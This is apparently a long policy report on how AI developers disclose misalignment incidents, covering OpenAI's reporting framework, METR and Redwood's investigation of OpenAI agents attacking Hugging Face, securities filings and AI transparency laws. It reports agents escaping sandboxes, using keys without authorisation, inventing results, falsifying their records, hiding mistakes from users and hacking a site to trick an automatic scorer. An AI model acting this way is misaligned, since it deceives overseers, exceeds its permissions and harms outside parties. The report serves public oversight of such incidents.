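A company that announces only the first example of each kind of misbehaviour hides how often it happens. Suppose a housing vendor admits in January that its chatbot once gave a tenant the wrong deadline. If the vendor then finds 400 more wrong deadlines and treats them as already reported, the public will know the mistake is possible but not that it is common.

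OpenAI has since made a good argument for reporting such cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes the company as saying that examples of misalignment may help other developers identify problems they might run into. Anthropic, for example, found its own three breaches in a review after learning about OpenAI's. If OpenAI had announced the wiki episode in June, other developers might have started looking a month earlier.

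OpenAI now largely accepts that its old approach to sharing incidents was inadequate. It said it was "past time" to define standards for doing so, and that misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, including events that are not security incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. OpenAI conceded that its disclosures of less serious misalignment had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or include them in the system card for a new model.

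Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams decide whether it warrants publication. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- *Ready for disclosure*: OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- *Minor investigation*: the target is 12 business days.
- *Larger investigation*: this is generally for complex cases involving third parties, and takes longer.

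OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the release of details. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. In the published reports, OpenAI explains what happened, what harm resulted and how it discovered the incident.

This timetable is clearly better than none. OpenAI also says that it favours publication when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and that it will publish before it has fully fixed the problem. But only OpenAI employees decide what to publish, and the company acknowledges that it still needs more objective criteria, which it hopes to develop with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

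The six reports published with the framework show how long disclosure used to take. Financial Express gives the dates OpenAI discovered several of the cases.

| What the model did | OpenAI discovered it | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |
| Used an access key without authorisation, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 25 May | 114 |
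| Wrote notes to itself about hiding mistakes from the user | 9 July | 69 |
| Added unrelated instructions to its own task summaries | 9 August | 38 |

Even the quickest disclosure took about 27 business days, more than twice the new target for a minor investigation. The file upload seems to date from October 2025, so it went unnoticed for about seven months, and OpenAI then went almost four more months without publishing it. A publication deadline can shorten only the second delay.

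OpenAI's targets are strict if the clock starts when an employee flags a case. But if it starts only when a team has judged the case ready, OpenAI could meet every target and still publish months after the event. Outsiders could check for such delays if each report gave the dates of the event, its discovery and the decision to publish.

The wiki episode shows why the choice of track matters too. If OpenAI had discovered it on 21 June and put it on the 12-day track, the public would have known by about 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also coordinated through a message board. Nobody can say whether the warning would have changed anything. But OpenAI might well have chosen the slowest track instead, because the wiki belonged to a third party. It says it would have used that track for Hugging Face. The incidents that affect outsiders most may therefore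 have no fixed deadline, unless OpenAI regularly uses early notices.

The framework's value also depends on whether reports keep coming. OpenAI's disclosure about US government websites came nine days after the framework, but it is unclear whether the company treated the disclosure as a report under the new rules. News coverage has focused on the first six reports, so it is a poor guide to how many have followed.

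### Six reports and tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI warned that the six reports described individual cases and should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. It added that they were not a complete list of known cases and did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers.

Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an exclusive for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. A News, which relayed the story, described the incidents as cases where models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to avoid monitors or escape a sandbox. Many of them have not become public.

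The figure of tens of thousands of incidents comes from unnamed sources and covers more than one company. It includes failed attempts and some cases from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. The figure therefore does not show that the companies hid tens of thousands of accidents.

A large total of escape attempts is also less surprising when developers run many tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial test where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would require about 670,000 runs, and Asianet Newsable notes that companies can carry out hundreds of thousands.

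It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The wiki episode could count as one incident, 3,700 (one for each name the agents used) or 17,000 (one for each post). If the companies count each run separately, a few large episodes could account for much of the total.

Anthropic's 1.5% figure is more informative than a count of six reports or tens of thousands of incidents because it measures how often the model tried something under specified conditions. For ordinary use, a developer could publish how many cases employees flagged, how many it chose not to disclose, and how much activity it monitored. Readers could then see whether six reports came from ten flagged cases or 10,000.

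### AI incidents in US securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also face a disclosure threshold they did not choose. Whether they must tell investors about an event depends partly on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) investigated how often AI incidents appear in these companies' official filings.

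Researchers began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed US companies that had developed, deployed or otherwise been linked to the system involved. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed in the following 12 months.

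| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only seven incidents (2.3%) received more than general language. Of the 278 incidents in the third group, 84 had language that matched both the technology and the harm. If the housing vendor were a listed company, it could warn investors that AI sometimes gives inaccurate answers without mentioning the 400 wrong deadlines.

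The seven incidents mostly involved large sums of money or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies made no specific disclosure about any of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors or the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content.

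Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 with limited harm. With so few disclosures, the study can't show whether severity affects the chance that a company discloses an incident.

Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident's absence from securities filings doesn't mean the company broke the law. These filings aren't meant to list every accident, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and the companies may have discussed some of them in press releases or on their websites, which the researchers didn't search.

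The researchers' main result seems robust. They read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the bottom two groups and found no specific disclosure that their searches had missed. The legal category is less certain because a second coder classified all three cases differently. However those disagreements are resolved, the total would still be between five and seven.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the study had to exclude 243 incidents involving private companies. Every incident in the study was already public. The study therefore shows that investors can't rely on filings to learn about known AI incidents, but it can't be used to estimate how many incidents nobody outside the company has noticed.

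### Reasons to wait

Companies can have good reasons for not announcing an incident straight away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in September that the company hadn't been as fast as it would have liked. He said it was trying to balance transparency with understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs" and working with the organisations affected. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so it could take investigators weeks to work out what a large group of agents did.

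An early announcement can do harm if it is wrong. Suppose the housing vendor finds 40 wrong deadlines on the first day and publishes a list of the tenants' case numbers. It later finds another 360. Some of the tenants affected by those may have checked the first list, concluded their deadlines were correct, and stopped worrying.

Publishing too soon can also help attackers. If an agent got into a company through a weakness that other companies share, a detailed report would reveal that weakness to criminals before anyone had fixed it. Security researchers therefore usually follow a practice called responsible disclosure, in which they first tell the people who can fix a flaw and give them time to do so. Legal proceedings are another reason for caution. The Next Web notes that 15 US states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and lawyers in such a case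 would want to check every public statement.

These are strong reasons to withhold technical details but weaker reasons to conceal that an incident occurred. In late June, OpenAI could have announced that its agents had posted on an outside website without permission and that it was investigating. That would have revealed no weakness and committed OpenAI to very few facts.

A company has even less reason to delay telling the people affected, who may need to protect themselves or may have evidence that the company lacks. On 5 September, more than ten weeks after the editing stopped on DSEwiki, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways.

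If a company published a separate report on every incident, however minor, readers faced with 20,000 reports would probably miss the few that mattered. The company could avoid this by describing serious or unusual incidents individually and publishing totals for the rest, as long as it explained how it had sorted them.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an investigation needs more time or the company is stalling, because the company holds the logs. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood, enough access to write their own reports. These came out with OpenAI's on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

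## Outside investigations on the developer's terms

OpenAI held the records that could explain the Hugging Face breach, so METR and Redwood could read them only if OpenAI agreed. Under this kind of arrangement, called permitted access, outside investigators need the consent of the company they are investigating for the scope and length of their work, the data they use and the terms on which they publish.

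Suppose a newspaper reports that the housing chatbot has been giving tenants the wrong deadline, and the vendor invites the tenants' union to investigate. The vendor lets the union spend two days in its office reading conversations from April, and reserves the right to strike anything confidential from the union's report. The union will learn much more than it could from screenshots. But if an engineer noticed the mistake in March and a manager told her to ignore it, the union won't learn that from the April conversations.

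### What makes an investigator independent

The obvious question is whether the company pays the investigator, but a company can influence the findings in several other ways too.

- *Pay*: whether the investigator would lose money by annoying the company.
- *Questions*: who decides what the investigator may look into.
- *Data*: whether the investigator can search the company's records or sees only what the company hands over.
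- *Time*: whether there is enough of it to read the data and follow up surprises.
- *Publication*: whether the company can delay, cut or reword the findings.
- *Return*: whether the investigator can come back with new questions, and whether the company will let anyone in again after a critical report.

A researcher who takes no money from a company may still depend on it for evidence, seeing only the documents it picked out. Financial auditors, by contrast, take money from the companies they audit but can usually ask for any record that bears on the accounts.

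### The terms at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, conducted it. They set out the terms alongside their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Pay | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
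| Questions | Seven, about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board |
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information and comment on drafts |
| Return | Two further visits, at OpenAI's invitation |

The team spent the free credits on analysing OpenAI's own data, so they were not much like a fee. But the team couldn't have done the work without them, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and it had to use an OpenAI model for most of the reading.

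OpenAI chose the dates, explaining that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software store that the agents turned into a message board, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those limits are sensible for studying the attack itself, but they exclude the first message boards, in May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, which continued until 19 July. The team also had no remit to check whether a model had gained administrator access to Artifactory before 26 June.

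Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. However, METR had wanted much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it thought investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

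At OpenAI the team got the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. It also agreed not to investigate:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
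- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked.

METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The team's investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind.

### Checking whether the data was complete

The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents whose part was less obvious.

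The team used the message board to check how much of the attack on Hugging Face the transcripts covered. It took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the matching transcripts for only three. That suggested the transcripts covered about a fifth of the attack, although with so few messages the true share could have been between 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

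In the draft it sent to OpenAI on 7 August, the team warned that it could be missing important events. OpenAI invited the team back on 12 August and later supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. They came from the two models involved, were dated 7–13 July, and contained the address of the main message board. When the team repeated its check, it found or probably found the author of 99 out of 100 messages.

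The team learned only on the third visit, from the additional transcripts, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If it had published after the second visit, its account of the first 285 transcripts might have been quite accurate, but readers wouldn't have known about the falsification.

The team had no power to demand data, but it could tell the public what was missing. On 3 August it had offered to proceed with the smaller set if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take substantially longer to collect. When OpenAI later supplied more transcripts, it may have wanted to avoid having the gaps published, or it may just have needed the extra week.

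The tenants' union could run a similar check by collecting 100 screenshots from tenants and looking for each conversation in the vendor's files. This would be a stronger test than METR's because the screenshots would come from the tenants, whereas OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and almost everything the team learned inside OpenAI was non-public.

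OpenAI used this power mainly to protect its intellectual property. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited the team to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, although the team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the team changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't tell how much the changes mattered. Emphasis alone can matter a lot. The team found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that one recognised it as malicious and refused, and opening the report with the refusal would leave a very different impression from opening with the 700.

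The team states in a redaction summary at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

This assurance is useful because the investigators, not OpenAI, make the judgement. If OpenAI had cut something important and barred the team from mentioning the cut, the team would have had to change the statement, and readers would have had a warning.

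The statement concerns only the team's own conclusions, and it can't cover records that the team never saw. The redactions noted in the text could still be important to other readers. A researcher who wants to prevent the next incident might care more about how OpenAI trained the model than about anything else in the report. OpenAI could also have removed a fact that mattered to Hugging Face's lawyers but had no bearing on the agents' behaviour.

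Even a small redaction can stop readers from checking a result. The team calculated that about 7.5% of the agents' running time was lost from the record when their computing environments reset. It thought this figure overstated the lost activity, which it put at around 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the team's reasons for the lower estimate.

OpenAI had more control over METR's earlier work in one respect. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain it to be dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to share its post with OpenAI "for review and approval", and a right of approval lets a company block even sentences that reveal no secrets.

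METR has also sometimes told readers what kinds of material it left out. When someone asked about redactions in its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato replied for METR that it had left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Such a list is more helpful than a general assurance because readers can decide whether the missing material matters to them.

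### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August too. METR's team hadn't seen it beforehand and wasn't tasked with confirming it, so METR's findings are not an endorsement of OpenAI's account. Both reports cover the attack, but the rest of their subjects are rather different.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors in May | Yes | Out of scope |
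| How OpenAI handled early warnings | Yes | Out of scope |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Yes | Out of scope |
| Plans to prevent a repeat | Yes | Out of scope |
| The agents' reasoning in their own words | Almost none | 30 excerpts, plus paraphrases |
| How the agents organised themselves | Briefly | In detail |

OpenAI's report contains the most embarrassing facts. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI shut down the compromised system, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out onto the internet again. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible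 for incident response had not yet understood the message board's significance.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the outside team couldn't investigate why staff had let the test continue. Although the 27 June warning fell within the agreed dates, OpenAI's response to it was out of scope.

The METR and Redwood team found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers as well as the answers themselves. This finding corrected a common belief, reported by The Decoder in July, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The team found that they could already generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. Hiding the answers more securely would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason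 for attacking.

The team also searched all its transcripts for agents that had thought about alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them went on to do so.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents, and any code or real examples of their messages. Hugging Face had included code in its own report a month earlier. METR partly filled this gap by summarising the instructions, in which OpenAI told each agent to use one specified software flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Readers would still need the full text to judge whether OpenAI worded the instructions badly.

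### Was it independent enough?

Critics objected that three people with six days and seven permitted questions could not properly investigate an incident on this scale. They objected most to the dates the investigation covered. Platformer points out that the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, which was outside METR's scope. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had highlighted that access as a step towards agents taking over an AI company. OpenAI does describe the break-in, including the agents' access to credentials for a service that stores its secrets, but readers must rely on OpenAI's account of how far it went.

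Another objection was that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because OpenAI could stop the visits or refuse to invite anyone after the next incident. The team largely conceded this in a footnote. It said it was aware that it might discourage companies from bringing in outside researchers, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers therefore have more reason to rely on the report's facts than on its tone.

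Some critics thought OpenAI would get the good publicity of an independent investigation without the full scrutiny, which is the problem of apparent oversight. OpenAI accurately describes the work as a review of "model behavior", but someone who hears only that outsiders investigated the breach may assume that they also judged OpenAI's safeguards and response. The team states clearly in its 91-page report that it did neither, but few people will read the report.

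One suggestion was that the team should have withdrawn publicly once it saw how much it couldn't examine. OpenAI had already announced that METR would take part, so a withdrawal would have embarrassed the company and might have won better terms. It might also have left the public with only OpenAI's report, which has almost nothing in the agents' own words. Staying was probably the better choice, given what the team learned about the agents' motives, although nobody can know what OpenAI would have offered.

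The investigators were much more positive than their critics. They pointed out that OpenAI had invited them back twice, answered their questions openly during an unusually busy period and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations.

The investigation is a good precedent for how much a company can show outsiders within a month, but a poor one for who chooses the questions. If other developers copy the terms exactly, outside investigators will keep explaining what the AI did and leave each company to explain its own mistakes. Some critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

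### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

A month after the report came out, Cotra (2026), who co-wrote the report, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should concentrate less on checking companies' claims. The piece gives a personal view of what outside evaluators can usefully do about the risk that humans lose control of AI.

Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of a model undermining human control are usually too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to do this, and a good score on a behavioural test may only mean that the developer trained the model to do well on such tests. An outsider who certified that a company had the risk under control would only be giving another opinion.

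Cotra would rather have investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for evidence that could settle them. They should then publish as much of that evidence as they can, a practice Cotra calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the investigators' judgement.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about safety standards. And the public could judge the investigators, so a company would gain less by choosing friendly ones.

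The complaint about vague claims applies to some of what developers publish more than the rest. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and an investigator with access could check this by reading a random sample of 100,000 monitored completions. If the monitoring caught nearly everything, the sample should contain no more than about ten cases, and finding 50 would show that the monitoring was missing most of them. Verification would be worthwhile for a claim like that, but much less useful for Anthropic's judgement that the overall risk is "low".

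The need to redact is a harder problem. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible and acknowledges that the Hugging Face team described its methods without publishing its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra tells careful readers of the report that their interpretation is "about as good as mine".

That seems too generous. The team could search about 1,300 transcripts, but its readers have only 30 verbatim excerpts. A reader who suspects that more agents hesitated over the attack than the team realised can't check. Paraphrases don't fully solve this, because the team sometimes couldn't tell what an agent meant, and readers would benefit most from the original words in those cases. The team left out one passage because it wasn't among the 30 and was too unclear to paraphrase.

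OpenAI's limit on the number of excerpts did less damage than it could have because the company let the team choose them, and an investigator has less reason than the company to pick flattering ones. Readers can also follow some of the argument from evidence to conclusion because the team explained, for example, how it estimated the completeness of its data and how many messages it failed to trace. If the team had written only that the data was "substantially complete", readers could not have examined that claim.

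Some evidence, such as a working method for breaking into other people's servers, should stay private whatever the company wants. In those cases, a second outside team could read the full evidence and report whether it agreed with the first team, much as STREAM proposes for dangerous biological details.

### Access before something goes wrong

Investigators who arrive after an incident have to negotiate while the company is busy and under pressure. METR has also worked with developers in calmer conditions. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR described the report as the first industry-wide assessment of risks from misaligned agents that companies use internally. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately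 acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a sandbox, inventing results or covering their tracks.

When one report covers several developers, each has less reason to hold back than it would if investigated alone, because a company that admits to escapes looks less unusual if its rivals do too. But readers can't use the 44 incidents to work out how often agents misbehave, for the same reason they couldn't use OpenAI's six reports. The assessment also covers only companies that agreed to take part.

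Outsiders whom a company allows to investigate can still miss what the company hasn't noticed. METR published the assessment on 19 May, a week after OpenAI's agents started leaving one another notes in Artifactory. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams first observed this message board around 26 May, so OpenAI could hardly have told METR about it before publication.

Evaluators who stayed at the company might do better. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who would work inside it but come from outside. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

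An embedded evaluator would have more time than the Hugging Face team and wouldn't need a new invitation after each incident. One at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the hacking test was still running. But the evaluator would have needed access to the security alerts as well as the models, and the freedom to ask about the staff's decisions, which the terms agreed on 29 July left out of scope.

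Working inside the company doesn't by itself give an evaluator the right to publish what they find. If staff had ignored the question on 27 June, the evaluator could have warned Hugging Face or the public only if the terms allowed it. A company could also honour its pledge and still replace an evaluator it found too critical, unless the agreement fixed the length of the appointment and gave someone else the power to end it.

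## Legal duties to disclose and reasons to withhold

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can publish only what the company has agreed to. Legislators can limit the company's discretion by specifying what it must publish and how quickly it must report an accident, and by letting an official demand its records. The public may still learn little, because developers must send many of these reports to government offices that keep them confidential.

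### Four sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, credits its "trust, but verify" approach to a group of experts the governor had convened. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same pattern. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and developers can sign a code of practice to show how they meet them.

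The three state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The housing vendor builds on another company's model, so it has no duties under any of them.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the duties in California, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* sets out the duties in Illinois and when they start.

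| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Main duties start 1 January 2027 | No. Ban on false statements starts in 2027, most other duties in 2028 | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Developer must publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus audit findings | Summary of training data; shortened safety documents where needed |
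| Goes only to an authority | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Full safety documents; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, security and public safety, with an explanation | Similar grounds | Published audit reports may leave material out | Public summaries may leave out sensitive material |
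| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's penalty is by far the heaviest for a large company. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach that sum.

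Developers send the most sensitive material to an authority, which in California is the Office of Emergency Services. Journalists can't obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk are also confidential.

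One argument for this secrecy is that a developer may write more frankly to an emergency office than to the public, and the office has more power to respond than a newspaper reader does. But if the office does nothing about an alarming report, the public won't know to object.

### Which incidents the laws cover

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

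The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion, so it would be reportable, if at all, only because of the agents' deception. It qualifies more easily in Europe, where the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web. OpenAI announced its role within a day of identifying its agents, so it met every deadline in the table except perhaps the 24-hour ones.

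A duty to report would probably have made no difference in the German wiki case, which OpenAI kept quiet. The incident injured nobody and doesn't fit the EU categories either, so the laws would have added less here than in the other cases.

California's deadlines are another weakness. They run from the day the developer discovers an incident, but Mondaq points out that the Act doesn't define "discover". A company could therefore count from a later date, as it could under OpenAI's voluntary framework. The developer is also the first to decide whether an event qualifies. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it checks each incident against the legal criteria and reports those that meet them.

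### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule within weeks of it taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the allegation and OpenAI's response.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

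OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had helped draft SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

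Neither group was a neutral observer. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed both for their communications. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty seems to have followed. The Midas Project couldn't sue, because only the attorney general can take a breach of these duties to court. An official explanation would have been useful even if OpenAI was right, since other developers need to know how strictly to read their own frameworks.

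The dispute shows a weakness in making a company's promises binding. A detailed promise is much easier to break than a promise only to take "appropriate" measures. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that SB 53 basically asks companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

OpenAI now designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its legal framework in California and also uses it as the public summary required by the EU code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. A promise made only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53, although the law's ban on misleading statements might still apply. OpenAI also describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory and open to substantial change.

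### What California's lawsuit could uncover

California's lawsuit of November 2026 is a much larger enforcement step, but its two main claims rest on older laws that are not specific to AI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety, and a public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's demands that a judge order changes to OpenAI's testing and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct matter more than the penalties.

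Others have also turned to general laws. The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in the summer cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under the Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private groups can sue under that law, but not over a missing SB 53 report.

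Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, may be the most valuable part of California's suit for public oversight. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial.

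The state had already tried to get information from OpenAI less publicly, by subpoena. Around the end of September, California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had ordered OpenAI to answer questions about cybersecurity incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which draws on the news site CyberScoop, the state was complaining by mid-November that OpenAI had sent little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

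No court has ruled on who is right, but the attorney general of OpenAI's home state claims not to have received detailed answers in about seven weeks, even with a subpoena. A legal power to demand records is far stronger than METR's invitation, but a company can still contest how much it must hand over and how soon.

### How regulators' files exposed missing drug trials

Drug regulation is good evidence that a legal duty to disclose can prevent companies from choosing which trials a regulator knows about. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials in advance, including how they will judge whether the drug worked. The FDA therefore knows about a trial even if nobody publishes it.

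Erick Turner and colleagues used US Food and Drug Administration files to identify 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They then searched the medical journals for each trial.

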